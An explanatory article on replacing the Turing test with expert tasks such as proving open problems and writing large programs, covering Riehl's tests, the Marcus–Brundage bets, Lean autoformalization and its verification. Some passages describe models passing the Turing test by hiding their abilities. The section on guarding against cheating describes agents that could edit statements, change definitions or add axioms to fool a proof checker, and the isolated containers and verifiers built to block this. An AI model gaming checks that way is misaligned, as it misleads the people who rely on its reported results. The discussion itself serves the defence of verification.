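# Proving open problems and writing whole programs as alternatives to the Turing test

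## From imitating people to doing expert work

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test of machine intelligence in 1950. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the questioner cannot tell which is which. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text by training on huge quantities of it. They now pass several versions of the test, which has made its limits clearer. An expert-task test measures whether a machine can complete work that normally takes a trained specialist. Instead of holding a conversation, the machine must produce something that can be examined, such as a proof of a previously unproven mathematical statement or a complete, working computer program.

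### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" but set it aside because any answer would depend on how people use the words "machine" and "think". He replaced it with a question about a game. An interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and tries to work out from their typewritten answers which is the woman. The man tries to cause a wrong identification, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before if a machine took the man's part.

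In Turing's sample questions, the interrogator requests a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of two five-digit numbers and a move in a chess endgame. Turing argued that questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour while excluding irrelevant matters such as looks and voice. Under his rules, the players may brag about their abilities as much as they please, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations".

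Turing also predicted in the paper that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Organisers of later contests turned this into a pass mark, requiring a program to fool 30% of judges in five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) and *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) both treat the figure only as a prediction. In Temtsin and colleagues' reading, the machine passes if interrogators identify it no more reliably than they identify the man in the original game.

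### How the test fared

The best-known early claim that a program passed the Turing test relied on the 30% mark. According to the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), thirty judges took part in 300 five-minute conversations at the Royal Society in London, each typing to a human and a machine side by side. The winner of the five competing programs, Eugene Goostman, simulated a 13-year-old boy and convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. Its creator, Vladimir Veselov, said they chose this character because the boy could claim to know anything, but his age made it reasonable that he did not know everything.

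In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes trying a version of the program online. When he asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest is bigger, it put off the choice and asked where he was from. It said a camel has "something between 2 and 4" legs, and later gave the same answer for an ant. Aaronson quotes Veselov himself as saying that the conditions of the contest had made things simpler and that there had been "no scientific breakthrough, but lots of media noise".

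The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) reported a far stronger result in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, whose findings first circulated in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online workers. In each game, one participant acted as interrogator and used a split screen to question another participant and an AI system at the same time. After five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the human. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. Two of the models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, played under two prompts, which are written instructions given to a model before the conversation starts. The plain prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied some background, such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to play an introverted young person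 who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent. A later run with 205 online workers had fifteen-minute games and used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human. Pure guessing would produce 50%.

| System and prompt | Students, 5 min | Online workers, 5 min | Online workers, 15 min |
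|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, plain | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28% | 42% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17% | 25% | – |

Across both groups, people picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human, over the real person, in 73% of its games. Without the persona, the same model won only 36% and did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

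Temtsin and colleagues had got the opposite result with an older model, GPT-4-Turbo. They set no time limit, and 97% of their 37 interrogators identified the machine. They also ran Turing's man-and-woman game, in which 43% of interrogators identified the man, which is not statistically different from guessing. This supports the 50% threshold that Jones and Bergen used. Temtsin and colleagues attributed earlier passes to the five-minute limit, since their own machine games lasted about fourteen minutes on average. The fifteen-minute run with GPT-5 makes it unlikely that time alone explains the difference. The model and the prompt had also changed. Temtsin and colleagues' prompt asked for formal language, while the persona that won in San Diego used slang.

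A Finnish version of the test followed in May 2026. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected Finnish judges to identify ChatGPT 5.2, because Finnish text is comparatively scarce in training data and everyday Finnish differs considerably from the formal language. They let the model write its own role prompt and set no time limit. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. A sample this small cannot rule out a modest ability to spot the machine, but the judges' accuracy was far below 97%. Speech was harder to fake, at least in *Human or Machine?* (2026), where human judges classified about 73% of spoken dialogues correctly.

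### What a pass leaves open

Judges may fail to pick out a machine because its text matches a person's or because they miss clues in it. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Beyond pass or fail*. They collected written answers to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding, paired each human answer with an AI answer, and had people and GPT models tell them apart. More than 3,800 people took part. The researchers measured performance with d′, which is zero for guessing and rises as judges get better at telling the answers apart. People scored 1.36 when they had to find GPT-4's answer and only 0.77 when they had to find GPT-5's. GPT-5, judging the same kind of pairs, scored 2.09. A simple statistical model that used only features such as length, typing errors and punctuation separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with about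 92% accuracy. So GPT-5's answers contained clues that people mostly failed to use. These judges read fixed answers and could not ask follow-up questions, so the figures do not carry over directly to live chat. But the Finnish games point the same way. Judges in those games who relied on language style, often taking colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, were wrong more often than right.

A program can exploit the same weakness more crudely by evading questions. In MIT Technology Review's *Rewriting the Rules of Turing's Imitation Game* (2015), the AI researcher Leora Morgenstern objected that Turing had meant the conversation to range over any subject and the machine to have to answer the interrogator's questions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, told Vice that Goostman's programmer had found a loophole in Turing's rules but had not solved AI.

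In Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, hardly anyone asked GPT-4.5 to do anything difficult. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked questions of knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were also especially likely to be right when they judged a witness to be human because the witness did *not* know something. To pass, a machine therefore has to hide what it can do. Turing's own example shows this, since his imagined player takes thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and replies 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explained that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, without showing off their knowledge. He and Jones conclude that the test is better understood as a measure of humanlikeness than as a direct test of intelligence.

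Jones and Bergen do see merit in the Turing test. In the three-player game, a machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets, and they doubt that superficial tricks alone could achieve this. They also value interrogators' freedom to press on any weakness they notice, which a fixed list of questions does not allow. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that Turing's paper was a thought experiment about the power of digital computers, and that early AI researchers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky never contemplated running it as a contest. This argument defends the paper but not the contests. Communications of the ACM reported that the scientists, philosophers and historians at a London meeting for the paper's 75th anniversary in October 2025 agreed that the test had outlived its usefulness.

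Turing himself raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play the imitation game well. His reply does not address a machine that does difficult things but converses oddly or not at all.

### Judging the product

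Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, called an act intelligent if it accomplishes something that people would call intelligent in a human being. This criterion, quoted in The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, fits a machine that does expert work. The essay objects that it also fits any tool with a moderately complex function. The objection is right for easy tasks, such as a pocket calculator's arithmetic, but much weaker for tasks that defeat every known routine and take specialists years of training. That is why later proposals for replacing the Turing test turned to research mathematics and large pieces of software. Morgenstern's complaint that chess programs beat nearly every human player but could not switch to checkers is harder to answer. Success at an expert task is evidence about tasks of that kind, and how far it extends to others has to be investigated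 separately.

The worth of a mathematical proof does not depend on who wrote it. A proof is a series of steps leading to the statement being proved, each of which follows from definitions, accepted starting points or earlier results. For example, a few lines are enough to prove that any two odd numbers add up to an even number, even though there are infinitely many such pairs. An odd number is one more than twice a whole number, so the two can be written as 2*a* + 1 and 2*b* + 1, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. Their sum is 2*a* + 2*b* + 2, or 2(*a* + *b* + 1), which is twice a whole number and therefore even.

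Examples, however many, do not prove a statement about all whole numbers. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number (one with no divisors except 1 and itself) for every whole *n* from 0 to 39. Someone who had tried those forty values might well conjecture that it always does. A conjecture is a statement that somebody has grounds to believe but nobody has proved. This one fails at *n* = 40, where the formula gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. The number 40 is a counterexample, a single object that shows a general statement to be false. Checking this counterexample takes one multiplication, though finding one may take years for other conjectures. An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question with no known answer in the literature. Many open problems ask whether a conjecture is true, and either a proof or a counterexample would answer them.

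A judge of proofs can make mistakes too. A research proof may run to hundreds of pages, and fluent writing can make a false step easy to miss. Mathematicians now reduce this risk with proof assistants, which are programs that check proofs step by step.

Programs need a different kind of check. A specification states what a program must do, and a software test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the specification. Suppose a program must report whether a given year is a leap year in the modern calendar. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that those divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. Four tests might require "yes" for 2024, "no" for 2023, "yes" for 2000 and "no" for 1900. A faulty program that checks only for divisibility by 4 passes the first three and fails the last. Without the 1900 test, it would have had a perfect score. The proof about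 odd numbers covers every case at once, but tests check only some of a program's possible inputs, so a score on a programming task is only as reliable as the tests behind it.

A sizable program also takes more than one reply from a chatbot. An agent is an AI model that works through many steps using tools such as a command line, which lets programmers control a computer by typing commands. It can write a file, run the tests, read the error message and change the file, repeating these steps perhaps for hours before a person looks at the result.

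Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. A benchmark's answers may appear in a model's training data, a problem called contamination, which can make recall look like reasoning. Open problems offer good protection because they normally have no published answer, although one may have gone unnoticed in an obscure paper. Asking a model to rebuild a well-known program offers much less protection, since the original code may be in the model's training data.

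## Proposed tests based on proofs and programs

Researchers proposed tests of expert work long before machines could attempt them. Some kept Turing's concealed participants and changed only the questions, while others did not conceal the participants and judged the work itself.

### Scientists, jobs and challenge problems

In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum (2003) proposed a test that kept the hidden players of the Turing test. He had spent decades on expert systems, programs that use a large store of specialist knowledge to solve hard problems in one narrow field. Some rivalled the best human experts, but none could have passed the Turing test, because they could do little outside their field. Feigenbaum wanted to test depth of reasoning, which he thought a more manageable goal than the breadth Turing's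 test required.

In his version, the organisers choose three fields, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, a computer plays alongside a member of the US National Academies, and another member from the same field judges them without knowing which is which. The judge poses problems and asks for explanations and theories, as with a colleague. The organisers can restrict the exchange to the field's jargon, so that command of everyday language does not matter. The computer passes if at least one of the three judges cannot reliably pick it out. This pass mark follows the computer scientist Jim Gray, who had set the goal of winning Turing's game 30% of the time.

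Feigenbaum noticed that a computer far beyond human ability would fail the test, because its theories and solutions, which nobody had yet reached, would make it easy to spot. Hiding the players' identities makes sense only while the machine is no better than the judge's colleagues.

In 2005, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test that doesn't require machines to pass as human. The test, which Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes, is whether AI programs can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The score is the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably, so it can show progress long before a full pass. Nilsson's lecture slides list sample jobs, including receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. There is no interrogator, and presumably whoever needs the work done decides what is acceptable.

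In the same year Paul Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, set out what makes a challenge problem useful. He compared a failed Turing test to a rejection letter, which gives no clue about what to improve. Cohen thought a good challenge should have a simple criterion of success and transparent, repeatable scoring, automated if possible. It should start slightly beyond current ability and get harder over time. He also preferred poor performance across a wide range of tasks to excellent performance on a few. One of his examples was writing a five-page report on any subject, to be scored by education professionals. Proofs and programs suit automatic scoring, because a computer can do much of the checking, but they cover a narrower range of tasks than Cohen wanted.

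*AI Magazine* devoted a special issue to successors of the Turing test in 2016. In the editorial, *Beyond the Turing Test*, Marcus, Rossi and Veloso (2016) called the original "highly gameable" and argued that no single test could measure something with as many dimensions as intelligence. They hoped for a suite of contests, the Turing Championships. Contributors proposed school science exams, questions about films, common-sense puzzles, building something from a bag of parts, and an "I-athlon" of varied events. Hiroaki Kitano, whose proposal was closest to research work, urged the field to build systems capable of Nobel-worthy discoveries. The editorial set no common judge or pass mark, and none of the proposals it described centred on proving theorems or writing software.

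### Riehl's tests for mathematics

In her talk *Testing Artificial Mathematical Intelligence*, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, replaced Turing's question with "Can machines do mathematics?" She argued that no single test could answer it and proposed nineteen. The tests are independent of each other because human mathematicians also have different strengths. She said that some were within reach of existing systems and that others might take decades.

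Seven of the tests concern teaching and learning, and twelve concern research. Each specifies who the judges are. Several require the machine to formalize mathematics, which means rewriting it as a formal proof in a language that a proof assistant can check. The table lists some of the tests.

| Test | What the machine must do | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | Catch and explain every mistake in a whole undergraduate class's answers to a problem set, with no false alarms | Students, teaching assistants and the instructor |
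| Reading comprehension | Summarize a recent research paper with no false statements or major omissions | The paper's authors |
| Counterexample | Help a human team find a publishable counterexample to a conjecture | The human co-authors and a journal's editorial board |
| Formalizing a proof | Turn a detailed written proof and its supporting results into a formal proof | The proof assistant, the maintainers of its library and the authors of the written proof |
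| Original proof | Find and formalize a new proof, with a summary in ordinary language | The proof assistant, library maintainers, and a journal's referees and editors |
| Original theorem | Do the same for a new statement as well as its proof | The same judges |
| Original definition | Invent a concept, then formalize examples of it and theorems about it | The same judges |

The later tests also have harder versions. For an original proof, the machine might settle an interesting open conjecture or find a proof that mathematicians consider beautiful. A proof assistant cannot judge beauty or whether a new definition is worth having, so human judges must decide more of the result as the tests move from solving problems to inventing concepts.

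Riehl also proposed that mathematicians should not count a machine-generated text as a proof unless it comes in two paired versions, one in ordinary language and one that formalizes every definition, theorem and proof. A proof assistant must accept the formal version, and human experts must vet both. This standard is stricter than the one journals usually apply to people. Riehl accepted that it would delay the recognition of machines as fellow mathematicians, but thought the gain in reliability worth the wait. Johan Commelin had taken a similar position in an online chat for users of proof assistants (Commelin and Rute, 2023). He wrote that ChatGPT was so good at producing plausible nonsense that he would believe a computer-generated proof only if a formal check backed it.

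### Marcus's bets

In May 2022 Elon Musk said that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the flexibility of human intelligence, by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered him a $100,000 bet against it. Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to do five things:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on
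- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a plain-language specification or by talking to a non-expert user, without merely gluing existing libraries together
- convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify

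Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the tasks. Marcus, who wrote the list with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, later added that a single system had to do all three, since three separate systems would not be general. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reported that other backers had raised the pool to half a million dollars within days, and that Musk had not replied.

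Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet. He and Marcus agreed on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024. They kept four of the five earlier tasks and dropped cooking to exclude robotics. The new tasks include learning almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and producing Pulitzer-calibre books and Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027.

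If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Someone betting only for money would take Brundage's side only if they thought his chance of winning was above 10/11, or about 91%. In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* were far less confident in him, giving Marcus an 83% chance. Both men promised to donate their sums whatever the outcome, so the bet decides only who picks the charity.

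A panel that both sides accept will judge the bet, with broad discretion. The judges will consider whether a task is feasible with modest resources, and the amounts suggested in the bet are a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The bet allows some tailoring of a system to a task, but not ten completely separate systems.

### "Arbitrary" proofs

Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2 September 2026) that the number of tasks AI had solved, out of the ten, "still looks to be approximately zero". For the proof task, this is hard to reconcile with what mathematicians reported that autumn.

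Most of their work uses Lean, a proof assistant with a large shared library of formalized mathematics called Mathlib. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026), a mathematician at the Sorbonne, wrote that formalizing research mathematics with AI had gone from possible to easy in six months. In two or three weeks, he and several collaborators had formalized a well-known theorem about the equations of fluid flow. The formalization took about 48 hours and came to 414,000 lines of code. A 145-page research paper of his own took about 36 hours. By November, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, were offering colleagues a basic set of prompts for formalizing any paper under 150 pages that relies on nothing outside Mathlib. In early December, Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with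 AI* described a much larger collection, spread over 42 code repositories.

A formal proof can pass the checker even if the statement it proves is not what the mathematician meant. Such a statement is called a misformalization. Liehr and colleagues warn that Lean certifies only that a conclusion follows from the assumptions, not that the statement means what its reader thinks. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, the home page of the large collection, accordingly states that people still need to verify how faithfully the formal statements match the originals.

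In *AIProver*, Ganesh (2026) scored translations for meaning as well as for passing the checker. The trial used 771 theorems and proofs that had no public Lean version. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, got 41.9% right by itself and 79.8% with the AIProver tools. In *AutoformBench*, Cabannes (2026) had mathematicians write and audit all 341 targets to avoid misformalization, and left the proofs to the models. Success depended less on the field of mathematics than on whether a model could build the definitions and intermediate results missing from the library.

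How much of this satisfies Marcus depends on the word "arbitrary". Read literally, it means every proof in the literature, so one failure would disprove the claim. After Davis discussed the matter with the mathematician Daniel Litt, Marcus and Brundage relaxed the task to require success on all of twenty papers from different areas of mathematics. The papers may rely only on results already in formal libraries, or on results that a limited amount of further reading can connect to those. A prediction market on the 2022 version, *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof*, instead requires success on at least 75% of the proofs that mathematicians post online in 2029.

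These readings differ so much in difficulty that a system could comfortably pass the prediction market's version and almost certainly fail the bet's. If a system succeeds on 75% of papers, and each paper is an independent trial, its chance of getting twenty out of twenty is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. At 95% the chance is still only 36%. A system needs to succeed on nearly 97% of papers to have an even chance of passing the bet's version.

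*Paper2Lean* (Liang, 2026) reports that an automated system turned twenty out of twenty research papers into Lean projects that passed the checker without gaps. But the papers all came from one field, mathematical optimization, and people reviewed and repaired the meaning of the formal versions before their release. A conclusive test would draw papers from different fields, allow no human repair and have experts compare the formal statements with the originals. None of these projects did all of that. AI can now formalize research papers, but how reliably it preserves their meaning is still in doubt. In August 2026, forecasters at Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs* put the chance of success before 2030 at 95.8%.

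Some published proofs also cannot be converted faithfully because they are incomplete. The system in *Beyond the Library* (2026) formalized the main theorems of seven research papers and exposed a gap in a proof published at STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference. Blanchet (2026), in *PaperFormalizer*, built a tool that stops and asks the author whenever a statement has more than one reading, on the grounds that only the author knows what it should say. In such cases a machine that reports the problem does better than one that quietly patches it, though it would get no credit for this under Marcus's wording.

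### "Bug-free" code

A length of 10,000 lines is no longer an obstacle. Yellow's *702,000 Lines, 65 Roadmap Items, Two Weeks* describes an experiment in which one developer used AI agents to build a 702,000-line program for the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, although Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin listed significant caveats.

The "bug-free" requirement is hard to check because, as *A benchmark for vericoding* points out, tests normally cannot show that no bugs remain. Suppose a program passes tests on 3,000 inputs drawn at random from those it will receive in use. If it failed on one input in a thousand, it would have about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of passing them all. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, but no number of runs can show that it is zero.

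A formal proof can cover every input, but only if someone has precisely specified what the program should do. Marcus's task starts from plain language, which often leaves cases open. A user who asks for a leap-year checker may not say which calendar to use. The year 1500 was a leap year in the Julian calendar but is not one under the modern rules, so the same answer could be right or wrong. Someone has to settle such questions before a computer can prove the program correct, and a non-expert user may not know that they exist.

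Proofs also protect only the parts of a program that they cover. Bowne and Spindler (2026), in *Infosec Decoded Season 6 #27*, discussed lean-zip, a file-compression program that AI agents had proved correct in Lean. Claude then helped to test it on unusual inputs and found two bugs after 105 million runs. Both were in code outside the verified part, so the verification had worked, but users could still have encountered the bugs.

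*In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, a prediction market on this task, calls "bug-free" silly and untestable and asks for "reasonably" bug-free code instead. The judges of the 2027 bet will also have to decide how strictly to read "bug-free". They also have to decide what "reliably" means, since one good program would not show that the next would be as good, and how much use of existing libraries counts as gluing. By late 2026 AI could clearly write programs of the required size. Whether it passes the task depends on how many faults the judges will tolerate, which the bet does not specify.

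### Arguments for and against expert tasks

Proofs and programs are easier than conversation to check without relying on a judge's impressions. A proof assistant applies the same rules to every author, and a second team can rerun a program's tests. The machine also gains nothing by imitating human weaknesses, as it did in the Turing test by hiding what it knew. It can still have an incentive to mislead, because it can score well by proving a formal statement that is easier than the intended one, or by writing a program whose faults the tests miss. But an expert can examine the statement or add a test afterwards, whereas an interrogator's five-minute impression leaves much less to examine.

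Success on these tests would also be of practical use, because a correct program is useful and a proof settles a question somebody wanted answered. Nilsson based his employment test on this link between success and usefulness. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes him as claiming that human-level AI would necessarily mean that machines could automate most paid tasks. The reverse does not follow, because a collection of special-purpose machines might do the same jobs without general intelligence. Nilsson knew this and argued for general systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs.

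The main objection is that these tests are too narrow, as Morgenstern argued about chess programs. A person who can prove new theorems can usually also follow a film or plan a journey, so we can infer a good deal about the person's other abilities from the proof. In a machine, these abilities may not go together. In an OECD chapter on testing AI, Davis warns that tests designed to distinguish between people can mislead when applied to machines. The bets with Musk and Brundage address the objection partly by mixing expert tasks with ordinary ones and limiting the use of separate systems. As a result, they no longer isolate ability in mathematics or programming.

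A second worry is that tests favour the work that is easiest to check. Mathematicians also choose which questions to ask and which concepts to introduce, and programmers help users decide what a program should do. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, try to include this work in ten criteria for a machine that discovers mathematics by itself. The machine must propose new definitions and theorems, pick out the few that are interesting and give reasons for the choice. It should be able to produce a research programme as well as a proof, and to keep making new discoveries by building on its earlier ones. They also want independent evidence, including human evaluation, that its choices are good. The broader test therefore loses some of the objectivity that made proofs attractive.

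### Results and understanding

The mathematician William Thurston questioned whether proofs are the right measure of mathematics. In a 1994 essay that Riehl quotes, he described the work of mathematicians as "finding ways for people to understand and think about mathematics". His main example was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a massive computer calculation. Thurston thought their proof was controversial because mathematicians wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that doubts about its correctness had little to do with it. He compared these mathematicians to beginners who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find they have no use for the list.

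Armstrong's 414,000 lines of Lean show that checking a proof can add little to people's understanding of it. Few people will ever read them, and the theorem they verify was already known. But formalization sometimes improves understanding. When it exposes a gap in a proof, the author learns something about the argument and has to either repair it or prove a weaker theorem. In *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues see proof assistants as a way to reconcile precision with intuition, now that human proofs are themselves stretching the limits of human comprehension.

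Thurston wrote that mathematicians are "those humans who advance human understanding of mathematics". Riehl accepts this aim but deliberately leaves out the word "humans", so a machine could qualify if people learned something from its work. Several of her tests measure this directly. In one, the machine identifies the main step of a proof, and in a harder version it explains the idea to an expert. In another, it turns a formal proof back into a detailed summary in ordinary language, and the people who wrote the formal proof judge the result. Understanding is harder to score than correctness, but experts can still tell whether an explanation helps them.

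Barkeshli and colleagues depart further from Thurston. They regard human mathematics as a small part of what is provable, and hope that machines will explore the rest. Their criteria allow a machine to justify its choices without natural language, for instance by calculating how much a new theorem shortens other proofs. Such a measure might select mathematics that is useful to other machines but that people can't understand. By Thurston's standard, such mathematics would not be progress until somebody could explain it.

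Thurston's argument is more convincing as an account of what mathematicians want from a proof than as an objection to using proofs to test machines. Finding a proof that specialists have failed to find for years is difficult whether or not the proof is illuminating, and Appel and Haken's calculation did settle the four-colour problem. A machine that finds such a proof has shown that it can do one part of a mathematician's work. A separate test is needed to show whether it can also explain the result or judge which question to work on next.

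## How mathematicians and proof checkers judge a machine's proof

Lean breaks a proof into steps so small that a short program can check every one of them. The work starts with definitions. Lean's library, Mathlib, defines odd integers as the earlier proof about sums of odd numbers did, and calls an integer even if it equals some integer added to itself. With these definitions, a person or a machine can write a formal version of that proof:

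```
theorem sum_of_odds (m n : ℤ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) : Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b + 1, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. In words, for any integers *m* and *n*, if *m* is odd and *n* is odd, then *m* + *n* is even. The labels `hm` and `hn` name the two assumptions so the proof can refer to them.

The last three lines are the proof. The first two unpack the assumptions, which gives an integer *a* with *m* = 2*a* + 1 and an integer *b* with *n* = 2*b* + 1. The third supplies *a* + *b* + 1 as the integer that equals *m* + *n* when added to itself, and uses `omega`, an automatic procedure for equations and inequalities between integers, to do the arithmetic.

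Lean expands these commands into a longer proof with every step written out. The kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs, then checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms (statements accepted without proof) or theorems it has already checked, and that the result is exactly the formal statement. If someone replaced *a* + *b* + 1 with *a* + *b*, `omega` should report failure, because doubling *a* + *b* gives 2 less than *m* + *n*. If a bug in `omega` produced a bogus proof instead, the kernel would reject it. Mathematicians who trust the kernel therefore do not have to trust `omega` or the AI model that wrote the commands.

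### What the kernel cannot check

The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches what a mathematician meant. In Lean, for instance, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, because the natural numbers include no negatives. So 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3, and the familiar rule *a* − *b* + *b* = *a* is false for natural numbers. If a formal conjecture contains such a subtraction by oversight, a model can disprove the formal version without answering the mathematician's question.

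Misformalizations like this may be more common among solved problems than among those attempted. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) tested language models on 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, which an AI agent had translated into Lean. Adamczewski expects at least some of the translations to be wrong, and the wrong ones to be easier to resolve. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 formal conjectures are faulty, and that a model resolves all of those but only 30% of the sound ones. About 15% of the conjectures it resolves (50 of 335) are then faulty, compared with 5% of the original list. The risk is lower for integer sequences than for most mathematics because their definitions are simple. People reviewed the 44 conjectures from this set that an earlier system had resolved and found no misformalizations.

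A result can become public before anyone has checked that its formal statement matches the original problem. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026, and 42% of them had complete Lean proofs. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed this match for the formal statements. A critical blog post, Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), reports that a website inviting people to point AI agents at open problems had already classed many machine-checked submissions as answers to the wrong question, but it does not give a number.

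Even so, a formal proof greatly reduces what people have to read. OpenAI's earlier release of ten results, in August, came with a file listing twelve main theorems and their locations in the Lean code. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, someone checking the translation reads twelve statements instead of 249 pages. They also have to read any unfamiliar definitions those statements depend on.

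The kernel also does not consult the literature, so it cannot detect whether somebody has already published the result, nor can it distinguish a trivial theorem from an important one. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that a mathematician still had to judge whether the August results mattered.

### Guarding against a model that cheats

A model that works on a conjecture for hours with a command line can also look for ways around the checker. It might edit the statement, change a definition so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or declare the conjecture itself to be an axiom. Adamczewski used three isolated containers, which are closed-off computing environments, to prevent this. None of them had network access:

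1. The model worked in the first container, and only the text of its proof could leave.
2. The second container compiled that text with a clean copy of Lean. Lean files can run arbitrary code while compiling, so this step had to be kept apart from the verdict.
3. The third container ran SafeVerify, a program that compared the compiled proof with a trusted copy of the statement and sent every step through a fresh kernel.

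SafeVerify rejects a proof if the statement or any definition behind it has changed. It also permits only Lean's three standard axioms. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as one, just as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same number. The third is a form of the axiom of choice, which allows a proof to pick an element from any nonempty collection. The command `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, fails the check because it adds a fourth axiom. A command that accepts a compiled program's output without having the kernel check the calculation also fails.

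Comparator, a newer program maintained by the organisation that develops Lean, does the same job independently. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open problems, uses it. Adamczewski used Comparator to recheck all of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions on the 492 conjectures. SafeVerify had accepted 147. Comparator did not confirm five of these because the formal statements of the conjectures had an unusual defect. It accepted two others that SafeVerify had rejected only for lack of computing resources. This lowered the total from 147 (30%) to 144 (29%). None of the differences between the two programs' results concerned whether a step in a proof was valid.

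Both programs still depend on the kernel, which had bugs of its own. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026. The bug let a malicious program get any statement accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, which Comparator prevents.

A more serious case followed three days later, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that passed the kernel. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's proof exploited a bug and showed nothing about the conjecture. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and the developers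 released a fix an hour after the report. The bug worked even against Comparator, according to Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026.

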